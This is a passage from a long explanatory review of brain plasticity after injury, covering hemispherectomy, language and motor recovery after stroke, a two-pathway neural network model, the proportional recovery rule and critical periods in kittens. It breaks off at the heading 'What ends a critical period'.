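Disease may cause a function to shift to the healthy hemisphere before surgery. Schijns and colleagues say this can happen after a stroke around birth and makes such patients ideal candidates for the operation. Recovery after surgery can then look remarkably fast. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* explains that the diseased hemisphere may have been masking changes that had already occurred in the other.

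Stopping the seizures can also improve function. *Outcomes of Disconnective Surgery in Intractable Pediatric Hemispheric and Subhemispheric Epilepsy* reports that the remaining brain works better once patients are seizure-free. Maallo and colleagues cite a large study of children who had various kinds of epilepsy surgery. A year later, 21 to 50 percent had improved in at least one area, such as attention, language or IQ. Such an improvement could mean that seizures had been suppressing an ability the healthy hemisphere already had.

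Comparing patients before and after surgery can therefore make the removed hemisphere seem less important than it was. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a series of 71 children who had surgery at an average age of 7.2 years and whose cognitive performance changed little afterward. Some may have lost abilities to the disease before anyone tested them, while others may have lost abilities in surgery but gained as much from the end of their seizures. The average alone can't show which of these happened.

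The volunteers in the scanning studies are also probably doing better than most patients. Kliemann's team deliberately recruited high-functioning adults, and Caltech's *patients missing one brain hemisphere show surprisingly intact neural connections* quotes a team member referring to "optimal outcomes." Ayzenberg's eight patients were all free of seizures and able to read and write. These studies can therefore show what one hemisphere is capable of, but not how often patients reach that level.

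Other factors could make one hemisphere look less capable than it is. A hemisphere that seems healthy before surgery may have hidden damage, and years of seizures or drugs could have affected its development. Smith and Young's patient had his operation at six months, so seizures and drugs had little time to affect him, but his left hemisphere could still have had an undetected abnormality. Kliemann's team hoped to follow children from before surgery, which would help separate these explanations.

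## How language recovers after stroke in infants and adults

A stroke has a clearer starting point than most diseases that lead surgeons to remove a hemisphere. A blockage in the left middle cerebral artery can destroy the same language areas in a newborn and a 60-year-old. The newborn often grows up to speak normally, but the adult may have aphasia for life.

In 1967, Eric Lenneberg compared case records of brain injuries at different ages and concluded that most children with even massive damage to one hemisphere before the age of two developed language normally or with only some delay, whichever hemisphere was damaged. He proposed that the two hemispheres are initially equally able to support language. Later studies gave mixed results. *Revisiting Lenneberg's Hypotheses About Early Developmental Plasticity* (Newport, Landau and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this may be because many of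 them combined different injuries, such as strokes and tumors, or included children who also had seizures or heart disease.

### People who had a stroke around birth

Perinatal stroke, which occurs between the 28th week of pregnancy and 28 days after birth, affects about one in 4,000 babies. *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* (Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had had a perinatal stroke in the left hemisphere with 12 healthy siblings. Each stroke had damaged at least a third of the cortex that the middle cerebral artery supplies. All 15 were born at full term, and none had epilepsy that drugs couldn't control.

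In the scanner, participants heard sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the sentence was true. In the control condition, they heard the sentences played backward and pressed the button if they heard a beep at the end. Comparing the two conditions separates the response to language from the responses to sound and to pressing a button. The stroke participants answered 95 percent of items correctly and their siblings 97 percent, so differences in difficulty probably don't explain the scan results.

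All the siblings relied mainly on the left hemisphere for this task. Fourteen of the 15 stroke participants relied mainly on right frontal and temporal areas that mirror the usual ones on the left. The exception had one of the two smallest strokes. The whole network usually developed on the right, even when the stroke had spared the front or the back of the left language territory. But some children with epilepsy use temporal areas on the left and frontal areas on the right, so the network isn't always on one side.

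The two groups also showed no significant difference on three of the four language tests, even for sentences with one clause nested inside another. On the fourth, a very easy comprehension test, the stroke participants scored 98 percent and their siblings 99.7 percent. With only 27 people, however, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly one standard deviation.

Newport and colleagues chose tests that required little memorizing or problem solving, because the stroke participants had slightly weaker short-term memory and processed information more slowly. This is a sensible way to test whether language itself developed normally. But school and work require both memorizing and problem solving, so the scores may overstate how easily the participants use language in everyday life.

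The researchers couldn't use magnetic pulses to test whether these people need the right hemisphere for language, because the pulses are unsafe for people at higher risk of seizures. But the extent of the damage provides some evidence. According to the 2017 paper, many participants had lost all the tissue the artery supplies on the left, and one had a stroke that affected the whole left hemisphere, yet all could hold a normal conversation.

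The right hemisphere usually handles the emotional tone of speech, so language might have crowded this function out. But when researchers asked participants to recognize happy, sad and angry voices, the stroke participants did about as well as their siblings. They used the right hemisphere for both emotion and sentences, but in largely separate areas. *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody* also reports that the layout of sentence processing in their right hemisphere resembles the usual layout on the left.

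### Children with lasting deficits

Many children with perinatal stroke do less well than this carefully selected group. The 2017 paper reports that 25 to 45 percent have some long-term impairment, often in movement or in executive functions such as planning. Bogavac, Jeličić and colleagues (2023), in *Arterial Presumed Perinatal Ischemic Stroke*, cite studies that found language impairment in 20 to 25 percent of these children, which they describe as no higher than among other children, and others that found it in up to 50 percent.

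They also describe a girl who had a massive stroke in the left hemisphere around birth and could barely speak at age four. After a year of speech therapy, she still had trouble with comprehension, vocabulary, word endings, complex sentences and storytelling. Her stroke affected much the same areas as the strokes in Newport's study, so a large left-hemisphere stroke around birth doesn't guarantee that language will develop normally in the right hemisphere.

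Age could explain part of the difference, since the girl was five and Newport's youngest participant was nine. Bogavac and colleagues report that children under seven with early strokes make more grammatical errors when telling a story, but those aged eight to ten use complex sentences. Recordings of the girl's brain activity had also shown abnormal spikes on the left. Seizures can interfere with learning, and Newport's study excluded people whose seizures were hard to control.

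Outcomes may also depend on whether language moves to the other hemisphere. *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children* (François, Ripollés and colleagues, 2019) found that changes in the right hemisphere predicted how well children with perinatal stroke produced language. *Structural networking of the developing brain* says that children whose language doesn't move there may have lasting trouble repeating speech.

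Other researchers have found that children's language is best when it stays on the left side of the brain. Newport and colleagues point out that many of the children in those studies had damage beside the brain's fluid-filled chambers. Such damage usually spares most of the cortex. A child whose language cortex on the left is healthy may do best if language stays there, while a child who has lost that cortex may do better if language develops on the right.

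### Language in the healthy right hemisphere

The right hemisphere may be able to support language after an early stroke because it already takes part in language during childhood. Olulade and colleagues (2020) scanned healthy children and young adults while they did the same sentence task. *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists* (Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2022) describes their finding that the left hemisphere responded strongly at every age. Most children aged four to six also showed clear activity in the matching areas on the right, but this became less common with age and was barely detectable in adults.

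A standard scan analysis only counts activity above a certain threshold, so it could miss a weak response. Martin and colleagues therefore reanalyzed the scans of 39 children and 14 adults without requiring the activity to be strong. For each person, they selected the same number of the most active voxels in the language areas on each side. They then flipped the right side onto the left and calculated the overlap as a Dice coefficient:

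D = 2|L ∩ R| / (|L| + |R|)

L and R are the sets of selected voxels on the left and on the right after flipping. A score of 1 means the sets match exactly, and 0 means they share no voxels. Adults averaged 0.27 in the frontal areas and 0.28 in the temporal areas, compared with about 0.18 and 0.15 for randomly placed voxels. The scores didn't differ significantly between age groups. Each person's right side also resembled their own left side more than other people's.

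So the response on the right becomes weaker with age but keeps its layout. It might only reflect activity on the left, passed through the corpus callosum, the band of fibers that connects the hemispheres. But other experiments suggest that the right side contributes to language, since disrupting either side with magnetic stimulation temporarily made healthy adults worse at judging the sounds of words.

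Newport's team therefore proposes that early recovery preserves and strengthens language on both sides of the brain instead of moving it to new areas. Recovery would then draw on latent capacity in the homologous area and would not be reorganization in the strict sense. The evidence is indirect because the strokes happened around birth, while the youngest children in the scanning study were four.

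### The first months after an adult stroke

Adults usually improve fastest in the first weeks and months after a stroke, but some make useful gains years later. The best-known account of how the brain changes during this period comes from Saur and colleagues (2006), who repeatedly scanned people recovering well from very mild aphasia. *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants* (Chang and Lambon Ralph, 2020) summarizes the results. A few days after the stroke, the left hemisphere responded much less than normal to speech. At about two weeks, activity had increased on both sides and was highest on the right. Months later, activity was again highest on the left.

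These people recovered well, so the sequence can't show what happens in severe aphasia. It also can't show whether the temporary increase on the right helped them.

### Does right-hemisphere activity help adults?

Long before brain scans existed, doctors had reason to think that the right hemisphere helps language recover after a stroke. Wilson and Schneck (2020), in *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, recount cases of people who recovered from aphasia and then lost language again after a second stroke, on the right side. Anesthetizing the right hemisphere temporarily had the same effect in some recovered patients. These cases are rare, but they show that at least some adults come to depend on the right hemisphere for language.

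According to a competing theory, the right hemisphere hinders recovery. On this view, the left hemisphere normally inhibits the right through the corpus callosum. Damage to the left releases the right from this inhibition, but good recovery requires language to return to the left. The disagreement matters for treatment because some researchers have used brain stimulation to increase activity on the right and others to suppress it.

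The activity could also accompany recovery without causing it. People with small strokes have more of the left hemisphere intact to activate, and they tend to recover better. People with large strokes may show more activity on the right and recover poorly, even if the right hemisphere is helping as much as it can.

Scanning studies have done little to settle the question. Wilson and Schneck reviewed 86 of them, with 561 relevant analyses, and found widespread problems. People with aphasia find language tasks harder than healthy people do, and effort and mistakes change brain activity. Many studies used tasks that don't isolate the language network even in healthy people. Many also tested large numbers of brain locations without adequately correcting for chance findings.

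The review found only modest and equivocal evidence that people with aphasia make extra use of the matching areas in the right hemisphere. It also found only modest evidence that the left language areas return to function over time, and no compelling evidence from repeated scans that the language network reorganizes. Saur's study was one of the 86, so the sequence of changes it reported is more a plausible hypothesis than an established fact. A more recent review, *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke Can Only Be Fully Understood*, also finds conflicting results in group studies and argues for following individual patients over time.

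Schneck, Levy and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid these problems in *Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex*. They scanned 70 people with aphasia and 45 healthy people during a language task that adjusted its difficulty to each person's performance. For each person with aphasia, they also estimated the language impairment to expect from the brain damage, using the damage and language scores of the other 69. They could then test whether brain activity predicted language scores better than the damage alone.

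Activity in the left posterior temporal cortex was the best predictor. The matching area on the right made a smaller contribution of its own. The researchers measured these contributions using f²:

f² = (R²with − R²without) / (1 − R²with)

R² is the share of the variation in language scores that a statistical model explains, with or without the area in question. The left area had an f² of 0.15 and the right area 0.08, conventionally a medium and a small effect. The study found no support for compensation by the right frontal lobe, by tissue around the damage or by the network that responds to mental effort in general.

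The right temporal area was less active in people with aphasia than in healthy people, though we would expect it to be more active if it had taken over language from the left. Schneck and colleagues suggest that the damage on the left reduced its activity, an effect called diaschisis. The area may have been part of the language network all along, with people recovering better when it keeps working. That would count against the idea that its activity is generally harmful. But the study compared different people at one point in their recovery, so it can't show whether the activity caused the better scores.

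*Dynamic functional reorganization in post-stroke aphasia*, a 2026 review, also links lasting gains from intensive naming practice to the right temporal lobe, as well as to tissue around the damage. The link to surrounding tissue conflicts with Schneck's results, although that tissue could matter for therapy without predicting differences in recovery between people in general.

If a weak language response survives in the right hemisphere, it's puzzling that adults can't make better use of it. Martin and colleagues suggest that a stroke may happen too suddenly for the right hemisphere to take over more language. Slow-growing tumors on the left lead to more language activity on the right, and to better language, than fast-growing ones do.

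### A computer model with two hemispheres

Chang and Lambon Ralph built an artificial neural network to test whether a difference in size between the hemispheres could explain these patterns. The network's task was to repeat short words. It received three speech sounds one at a time and then had to produce them in the same order. Signals traveled from input to output through separate left and right pathways, each with two layers of artificial neurons, or units. The first layer in each pathway also received a copy of its own previous activity, which served as a short-term memory.

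The simulation had four steps:

1. The researchers gave each layer 60 units on the left and 30 on the right. The two sides were otherwise alike.
2. They trained the network on 200 words, for 300,000 presentations in all. It then repeated more than 98 percent of the words correctly, and more than 96 percent of made-up words. They trained 20 copies from different random starting weights to represent different people.
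3. To simulate a stroke, they disabled 10 to 100 percent of the units in the first layer on one side and added random noise to that layer's connections.
4. They retrained the damaged network on the same words for another 100,000 presentations.

Before choosing the 60–30 split, they had divided the same 90 units in other ways. Every version learned the task about equally well, but the larger side contributed more than its share of the units would suggest, because its units were also more active on average. A difference in size was therefore enough to produce a dominant side that still shared the task with the other. This resembles speech production in healthy adults, which *Mapping the task-general and task-specific neural correlates of speech production* found to involve both hemispheres but favor the left.

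The table shows how the network recovered after four of the simulated strokes.

| Damage to first layer | Repetition after retraining | Side producing more output activity |
|---|---|---|
| Left, 20% | Good | Right for a short time, then left |
| Left, 50% | Partly recovered | Right |
| Left, 80% | Poor | Right |
| Right, 80% | Almost fully recovered | Left |

The difference between left and right damage matches a large study of patients, in which 49 percent of those with a left-hemisphere stroke had trouble repeating speech, compared with 5 percent of those with a right-hemisphere stroke. The model recovered somewhat too well from damage on the right. After mild damage on the left, it also reproduced Saur's sequence, with activity rising most on the right and then falling there while remaining stable on the left. This match is less impressive because the researchers chose where to divide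 the retraining into early, middle and late phases.

The model shows how activity on the right can accompany poor recovery without causing it. After severe damage on the left, the right pathway supplied most of the remaining ability but couldn't restore normal performance. Activity could also rise without being useful. After moderate damage on the left, activity on the right increased quickly while accuracy hardly changed.

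The researchers also checked whether words that should sound similar produced similar patterns of activity inside each pathway, and this measure tracked accuracy much more closely than total activity did. It reflects how well a pathway represents the words, whereas total activity only reflects how much the pathway is being used. A similar analysis of patients' scans might therefore be more informative than looking for active areas.

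The model didn't need the hemispheres to inhibit each other. When the researchers added connections between the pathways and let training set their strength, not all of them became inhibitory, and the network recovered to a similar level. When they allowed only inhibitory connections, training reduced most of them almost to zero. The patterns can therefore be explained without inhibition, though real hemispheres may still inhibit each other.

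Chang and Lambon Ralph conclude that the right pathway fails after severe damage because it is too small. But they also report that a network with only one pathway could do the task with 30 units per layer, the same number as the right pathway, so size may not be the whole explanation. The right pathway also began retraining with weights already trained for a minor role, while a new network starts from random weights. The model is much simpler than human language, since it repeats short words without understanding them.

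## How movement recovers after stroke

Monkeys pick up small objects between finger and thumb much as people do, so researchers can test explanations of motor recovery in ways that are impossible with aphasia. They can map a monkey's motor cortex, destroy part of it, wait for the hand to recover, and then switch off the area they suspect of supporting the recovered movement. With patients, they have to rely mainly on scans and clinical scales.

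### From the first hours to the chronic stage

Neurons that lose their blood supply stop working within seconds and show structural damage after about two minutes. They run out of the energy to control the flow of ions and water across their membranes, and many die. The tissue around this dead core is alive but barely works. *Early and Moderate Sensory Stimulation Exerts a Protective Effect on Perilesion Representations* describes both zones in the touch cortex of rats. In the second hour after a small stroke, neurons in the core did not fire, and those around it fired little and did not respond to touch. In rats that received no tactile training, the loss of the forepaw map had spread further 9 or 14 days later.

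Areas far from the injury change too. Some become less active, an effect called diaschisis, and the changes can begin almost at once. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, researchers switched off the hand area of the left primary motor cortex (M1) in two macaques with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. They recorded from premotor cortex, which lies in front of M1 and helps to control grasping. Activity there changed rapidly in both hemispheres, and the monkeys were doing their task again about half an hour after the injection. New fibers can't grow in that time, so the loss of M1 must have affected premotor cortex through existing connections.

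Over the following days and weeks, the balance between excitation and inhibition shifts around the injury, and surviving neurons sprout new fibers. Hoogewoud, Hamadjida and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Functional Recovery of Manual Dexterity after Unilateral Spinal Cord Lesion*, cite anatomical work in which the projection from premotor cortex to touch cortex became stronger after damage to primary motor cortex (M1). They suggest that this might improve movement by linking it more closely to touch. That's reasonable, but finding extra fibers doesn't show that the animal uses them.

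Pathways to the spinal cord can also grow stronger. M1 supplies only about half of the fibers that run there from the frontal lobe, and premotor cortex and neighboring areas supply the rest. A separate pathway, the reticulospinal tract, starts in the brainstem. *Identifying the role of the reticulospinal tract for strength and motor recovery* summarizes an experiment in which researchers destroyed the elbow area of M1 on one side in macaques and then trained the animals intensively. Gross reaching returned within a few weeks, and after 16 weeks the monkeys reached about as fast as before the injury. No elbow area had reappeared in the damaged M1, and the M1 on the other side had hardly changed, but the affected arm was more strongly represented in the brainstem region where the reticulospinal tract begins. The monkeys apparently recovered without a new elbow area in M1, though reaching demands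 much less of these pathways than moving one finger at a time.

### Hand maps in squirrel monkeys

The standard evidence for remapping after stroke comes from Randolph Nudo's experiments on squirrel monkeys. Researchers map motor cortex by passing a weak current through a fine electrode at one point after another and noting which part of the body moves. Makin and Krakauer accept that these maps are more informative than touch maps because they show that a patch of cortex can drive a movement.

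Nudo and colleagues (1996) destroyed a small part of the hand area in monkeys' M1 and then retrained the monkeys to use the hand skillfully (*Neural substrates for the effects of rehabilitative training on motor recovery*). The monkeys repeatedly extracted food pellets, according to Discover's *Exercising the Brain*. The undamaged part of the hand area kept its size, and in some monkeys it expanded into cortex that had previously moved the elbow and shoulder. The monkeys also regained their skill. Nudo's team concluded that training can shape how the surrounding cortex changes and that this cortex may play an important part in recovery.

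Two related experiments make that conclusion harder to accept. In one, the monkeys had no training after the stroke. *Behavioral and neurophysiological effects of delayed training following a small ischemic infarct* (Barbay, Plautz and colleagues, 2006) describes the other, in which five monkeys began training only after a month. The table combines their results with figures from Makin and Krakauer and from *Cortical Plasticity during Motor Learning and Recovery after Ischemic Stroke*.

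| Training after the stroke | Surviving finger or hand area in M1 | Hand skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 50% smaller after one month, 25% smaller after four | Back to its old level in about two months |
| From the fifth day | Preserved, sometimes enlarged | Back to its old level in three to four weeks |
| After one month | Much smaller, and stayed so despite training | Recovered about as well as with early training |

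The untrained monkeys were regaining their skill in the same weeks that the finger area shrank. Nudo and colleagues also reported that, without training, the neighboring tissue did not come to represent the movements once represented in the destroyed tissue. Makin and Krakauer conclude that an enlarged map shows that an animal has trained but does not cause its recovery. They compare this with two studies of healthy animals learning a new skill, which found that the map expanded at first and then shrank again while the animals kept the skill.

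This is convincing evidence that monkeys can recover without an enlarged hand map. The cortex around the lesion may still have helped them, though, because the lesion in the untrained monkeys destroyed only about 30 percent of the finger area, and a smaller map could have been enough. Like the touch maps described earlier, these maps are simplified, since each point is typically labeled with the movement that needs the least current. A point that has switched from "finger" to "elbow" may still be able to move the finger.

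Pellet counts could also miss differences in how the monkeys moved. In monkeys whose training was delayed, Barbay and colleagues found more points where the current produced two normally independent movements at once. The groups were small as well. Discover reports that four of the nine monkeys with lesions were retrained, and Makin and Krakauer mention detailed before-and-after maps from three.

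### Silencing the cortex that survived

If the remaining part of M1 supports the recovered movement, switching it off should bring the deficit back. Researchers call this a double-lesion test, although the second "lesion" is often temporary. In *Mechanisms of recovery of dexterity following unilateral lesion of the sensorimotor cortex*, Liu and Rouiller (1999) ran such a test on two adult macaques.

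The researchers first injected a toxin into the M1 area for each monkey's preferred hand. The toxin destroyed the hand area and spread into touch cortex. Within minutes the monkeys lost all dexterity in that hand, and for one to two months they showed no improvement. Over the next three to four months they improved, but only to 30 percent of their score before the injury. Nine months after the injury, electrical stimulation of M1 in either hemisphere produced no visible movement of the recovered hand.

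The researchers then used muscimol to silence different areas of cortex. Silencing premotor cortex in the damaged hemisphere abolished the recovered dexterity, but silencing M1 on either side had no effect. Makin and Krakauer consider double-lesion studies perhaps the strongest evidence against reorganization. Premotor cortex already contained a map of the hand, so in their view no other part of M1 had to become a hand area.

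Later work from the same laboratory complicates this. Hoogewoud and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the two monkeys and added five more. Their test used a board with 50 small slots, each containing a food pellet that the monkey could remove only with finger and thumb. Half the slots were vertical, and the other half were horizontal and harder because the monkey also had to turn its wrist. The original analysis had counted only the pellets retrieved in a minute, but the new one also measured how long the finger touched each pellet before the monkey got it out.

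The table lists the seven monkeys by the size of the lesion in M1. Recovery is each monkey's final score as a percentage of its score before the injury. The last two columns show which areas, when silenced, made the monkey perform worse.

| Lesion (mm³) | Recovery, harder slots | Recovery, easier slots | Silencing M1 | Silencing premotor cortex |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 14 | 90% | 100% | Both | Harder only |
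| 20 | 91% | 87% | Both | Both |
| 20 | 36% | 94% | Both | Both |
| 42 | 60% | 84% | Both | Both |
| 63 (1999) | 29% | 46% | Harder only | Harder only |
| 78 | 77% | 77% | Easier only | Easier only |
| 113 (1999) | 9% | 59% | Harder only | Harder only |

Silencing M1 affected every monkey in at least one condition, including the two from 1999, so the remaining M1 tissue does contribute to recovery. Its contribution was clearest after small lesions, which leave more of M1 intact. Hoogewoud and colleagues think monkeys with large lesions depend more on areas outside M1.

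This doesn't support the idea of a takeover, however, because the surviving tissue may have kept its original function. Five of the monkeys still had some hand territory in M1, and the researchers aimed the drug at it. In the two from 1999, they injected it where stronger currents could still produce some effect on the hand.

Silencing the upper part of premotor cortex did not affect dexterity in healthy monkeys, but most of the injured monkeys had come to depend on this area, as with the deaf cats. The change therefore meets the criterion of mattering for behavior, though nothing in the experiment suggests a new computation. Latent capacity would explain it, since premotor cortex already had a hand map and its own fibers to the spinal cord.

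The drug might have leaked from premotor cortex into M1. The researchers think this is unlikely because the drug spreads only 1 to 2 mm, and most of the premotor injections were further than that from the original hand area. Three of the five new monkeys had also received an antibody meant to encourage nerve growth, but silencing had similar effects in treated and untreated animals.

### Forced use in mice

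The mouse whisker experiment, described at the start as an example of unmasking, shows what can happen to individual neurons near a stroke. After the stroke destroyed one whisker's barrel, fewer cells in the surrounding barrels responded to that whisker, and their responses were weaker. A diagram that Makin and Krakauer reproduce shows that the proportion of responsive cells returned to normal without treatment, but their responses stayed weak unless the experimenters plucked the other whiskers.

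Neither improvement required neurons to change what they respond to. The researchers said the experiment called into question the remapping model that had guided stroke research for decades. But the experiment involved a small lesion in touch cortex, and a mouse sensing with one whisker faces a much simpler problem than a patient coordinating the muscles of a hand.

### The case for remapping

Edward Taub developed constraint-induced movement therapy, a treatment for people that resembles the whisker plucking. The patient's good hand is restrained for much of the day so that they have to use the affected one. The therapy grew out of experiments on monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm and stopped using it. Behavioral training could get them to use the arm extensively again. Taub, Uswatte and Mark (2014) report in *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* that the therapy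 helps stroke patients even years after the injury. They also report that it produces large changes in the brain, and that patients with larger changes improve more.

Ramanathan (2006) makes a similar argument from rats, using a better map. Brief pulses of current produce only twitches, but half a second of stimulation produces complex, multi-joint movements. After an injury to motor cortex, training expanded the areas that produced particular complex movements. The rats that recovered best were those in which stimulation could again produce the movement patterns the injury had disrupted. This measure is closer to what the animal needs than the size of a finger area is, and it partly answers the objection that map changes have nothing to do with behavior.

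A correlation between map changes and recovery doesn't show that the map changes caused the recovery. An animal that uses its paw more will recover better, and the extra use may also change its map. In Nishibe, Urban and colleagues (2014), *Rehabilitative Training Promotes Rapid Motor Recovery but Delayed Motor Map Reorganization*, rats regained skill before their maps changed. The map change therefore can't have restored the skill, but it could still help stabilize it. The success of constraint-induced therapy is also ambiguous. If monkeys that had stopped using an arm could be persuaded to use it again, they must have kept some of their ability.

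The best evidence for the defenders comes from an experiment that went beyond correlations. Murata, Higo and colleagues destroyed the finger area of M1 in macaques (*Temporal Plasticity Involved in Recovery from Manual Dexterity Deficit*, 2015). The monkeys then practiced for 30 minutes a day, taking a piece of potato through a small opening. Brain scans showed that part of premotor cortex was more active early in recovery than before the injury (Imaging Technology News, 2015). Murata and colleagues found that the cortex next to the lesion contributed especially late in recovery.

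Before the injury, silencing that neighboring cortex had disturbed several kinds of grip. Late in recovery, it disturbed only the precision grip between finger and thumb. RIKEN (2015), a Japanese research institute involved in the work, describes the area as having become devoted to that grip. The area's role did change in a way that affects behavior, but "takeover" overstates the change because the area was helping to control the hand from the start. According to a second RIKEN article, most strokes do far more damage than these lesions, though Hirotaka Onoe, one of the researchers, thinks such experiments still add to the understanding of rehabilitation.

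### Scans of patients during recovery

Makin and Krakauer describe researchers who scanned stroke patients repeatedly over a year and did not find the large changes in motor maps that should appear if recovery in people depended on them. The patients' arm function improved substantially, but M1 activity while they pressed keys with single fingers of the affected hand stayed stable on both sides of the brain. The researchers also compared resting-state connections between five touch and movement areas, and found no systematic difference between patients and healthy people during the early months, when recovery is fastest.

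These results count against large-scale reorganization, much as the scans of people before and after amputation do. They provide less evidence about smaller changes. The average over a whole area can stay the same while neurons within it change their roles, and opposite changes in different patients can cancel out in an average over patients. Patients who can't move their fingers can't press a key, so the scans are least informative about the most severe cases. Makin and Krakauer expect much of the recovery to come from the brainstem or spinal cord, and scans of the cortex would miss a stronger pathway there.

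### The proportional recovery rule

Clinicians often measure arm recovery with the Fugl-Meyer scale, which gives up to 66 points for movements of the arm and hand. In 2008, researchers proposed that most patients regain about 70 percent of the points they have lost within three to six months:

Predicted gain = 0.7 × (66 − initial score)

A patient who starts at 26 has lost 40 points and should gain 0.7 × 40 = 28, reaching 54. One who starts at 56 has lost 10 and should gain 7, reaching 63. Some patients, mostly with severe initial impairment, gain far less than the rule predicts, and many studies analyzed them separately.

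The rule attracted attention because it appeared to hold in different countries and with different amounts of therapy. This suggested that a biological process restores a fixed share of lost function regardless of therapy. The correlations were also remarkably strong for clinical data.

In 2019, two groups of critics argued that the correlations were misleading. The rule relates the initial score to the change from the initial score, so the same number appears on both sides. Suppose that the initial score X and the final score Y are completely unrelated but vary by the same amount. Someone with an unusually low X will still tend to show a large gain, because their Y will probably be closer to average. The correlation between X and the gain, Y − X, is:

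r = (ρk − 1) / √(1 + k² − 2ρk)

Here ρ is the correlation between the initial and final scores, and k is the standard deviation of the final scores divided by that of the initial scores. With unrelated scores (ρ = 0) and equal standard deviations (k = 1), r is −1/√2, or about −0.71. If researchers use the points lost instead of the initial score, r becomes +0.71, which looks like good support for the rule.

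The problem gets worse when the final scores are bunched together, which happens easily on this scale because the maximum is 66 and many patients with mild impairments finish near it. Suppose the final scores vary only 30 percent as much as the initial ones, which is the spread that a perfect 70 percent rule would produce. Even if the two scores are unrelated, r is then about −0.96. A researcher could report that the initial score explains 92 percent of the variation in recovery even though it does not predict a patient's final score.

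If researchers use outcomes to identify the patients who recover poorly, and then exclude those patients, they remove the cases that contradict the rule, so the rule fits the rest.

None of this proves the rule false. Initial and final scores are related in real patients, since people with mild impairments usually end up better off than people with severe ones. Defenders reply that the critics' argument discredits a particular statistic but leaves open whether patients regain a roughly constant share of what they lost. That is a fair reply, but the data could look much the same if everyone had a similar chance of gaining a given number of points until they reached the top of the scale.

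Later analyses compare such patterns directly or model repeated measurements from each patient. They tend to divide patients into several groups that recover by different fractions and at different speeds. The 70 percent figure still holds as a rough average for people with mild or moderate impairment, but it predicts an individual's recovery much less accurately than the early correlations implied. It is also weak evidence for a single biological process.

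### When to train, and how much

Animal experiments suggest that recovery does not follow a fixed course, because the timing of therapy affects it. In one experiment, rats began a program of training and stimulating housing 5, 14 or 30 days after a stroke. Those that started on day 5 improved most, those that started on day 14 improved somewhat less, and those that started on day 30 did no better than untreated rats. The day 5 group also grew more branches on neurons in the undamaged motor cortex.

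Researchers call this early phase a sensitive period, a time when the same experience has a larger effect than it would later. Barbay's results only partly fit this idea. Delaying training by a month changed what happened to the monkeys' maps, but they still regained their skill. Their lesions were small, and testing monkeys that would have recovered anyway can't reveal much about the best time to train.

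Trials in people need a control group at the same stage after stroke, because most patients improve in the first months with or without extra therapy. The Critical Period After Stroke Study, published in 2021, randomly assigned 72 patients to receive 20 extra hours of arm training at one of three times or not at all. A year after the stroke, those who had trained at two to three months scored about seven points higher than the controls on a 57-point test of arm use. Those who had trained within the first month scored about five points higher. Training at six months or later gave a benefit of about two points, which could easily have been chance.

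This is the most direct evidence for a sensitive period in people. The groups averaged fewer than 20 patients, so the difference between five and seven points means little and doesn't establish that the third month is the best time. Starting earlier and doing more isn't always better. In a trial of 52 patients who began constraint-induced therapy about ten days after a stroke, those who received the larger dose had recovered less at three months.

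The effect of dose is also uncertain in the chronic stage. One trial gave 85 people with long-standing weakness different amounts of practice, from 3,200 repetitions of a task to 9,600 or more. They improved modestly, but those who practiced more did not improve more. In a trial of 222 patients three to nine months past their stroke, constraint-induced therapy improved arm use more than usual care did. But usual care often involved little or no treatment, so the trial couldn't show whether the restraint itself was important.

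Most of these trials measured whether patients could complete tasks such as picking up a block, which doesn't separate true recovery from compensation. The SMARTS 2 trial gave 24 patients 30 extra hours of intensive arm training in the first weeks after a stroke. They did better on the 57-point test of tasks than similar patients from earlier studies who had received ordinary care, but no better on the Fugl-Meyer scale, which is closer to a measure of normal movement. The extra training may mostly have taught them to make better use of the control they had, though a comparison with patients from other studies is weaker than a randomized one.

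In monkeys, researchers can film the fingers and compare each grip with the same animal's grip before injury. Hoogewoud and colleagues found that, after damage to M1, monkeys that went back to their original finger movements retrieved more pellets from the harder slots. There was no such relationship for the easier slots. They also cite earlier work by Murata's team, in which intensive training helped monkeys regain the original precision grip, while untrained monkeys mostly found other ways to pick up the food.

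## How age at injury affects recovery, in brains and in artificial networks

An infant can lose most of the left hemisphere's language areas and still grow up to talk normally, and blindness often changes the visual cortex more when it begins early. Both facts suggest that a young brain copes better with damage. But its flexibility also makes it more vulnerable. A few months of abnormal input can do lasting harm to an infant's sight and leave an adult's almost unaffected. Neuroscientists use the term "critical period" for a stage of development when experience has such a large and lasting effect.

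### Kittens with one eye closed

The standard example comes from experiments that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published in 1963. They sewed shut the right eyelid of newborn kittens, shortly before the eye would have opened, and left it closed for several months. When they reopened the eye, the kittens saw very poorly with it.

Hubel and Wiesel recorded from neurons in the left primary visual cortex (V1). In a normal cat, many of these neurons respond to both eyes, and slightly more prefer the right eye, on the opposite side, than the left. In kittens whose right eye had been closed, the vast majority responded only to the left eye. Closing an adult cat's eye shifted the responses far less.

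Textbooks often describe the loss of vision in an eye that was closed early in life as a takeover by the other eye. The primary visual cortex (V1) contains alternating stripes of neurons that respond more strongly to one eye or the other. On this account, the open eye took over the closed eye's stripes while the cortex was still developing, which left too little circuitry to serve the closed eye when it reopened.

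Makin and Krakauer think the stripes are misleading, because they come from a winner-takes-all map like those of the fingers. The open eye's signals already reached most of the neurons it supposedly captured, so those signals only had to gain influence. Recordings from mice fit this account, since individual neurons shifted toward the open eye while the other was closed and returned to their earlier preference after it reopened. Kittens can also regain much of their lost vision if they can use both eyes together, which would be surprising if the closed eye's circuits were gone.

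Anatomical studies of kittens with one eye closed show that the fibers carrying that eye's signals into V1 lose many of their branches within about a week, so the wiring changes as well as the strength of existing synapses. The neurons still process sight, though, so this plasticity doesn't show the young cortex performing a new computation. Makin and Krakauer also find no clear evidence that the open eye benefits from the extra cortex.

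### What ends a critical period

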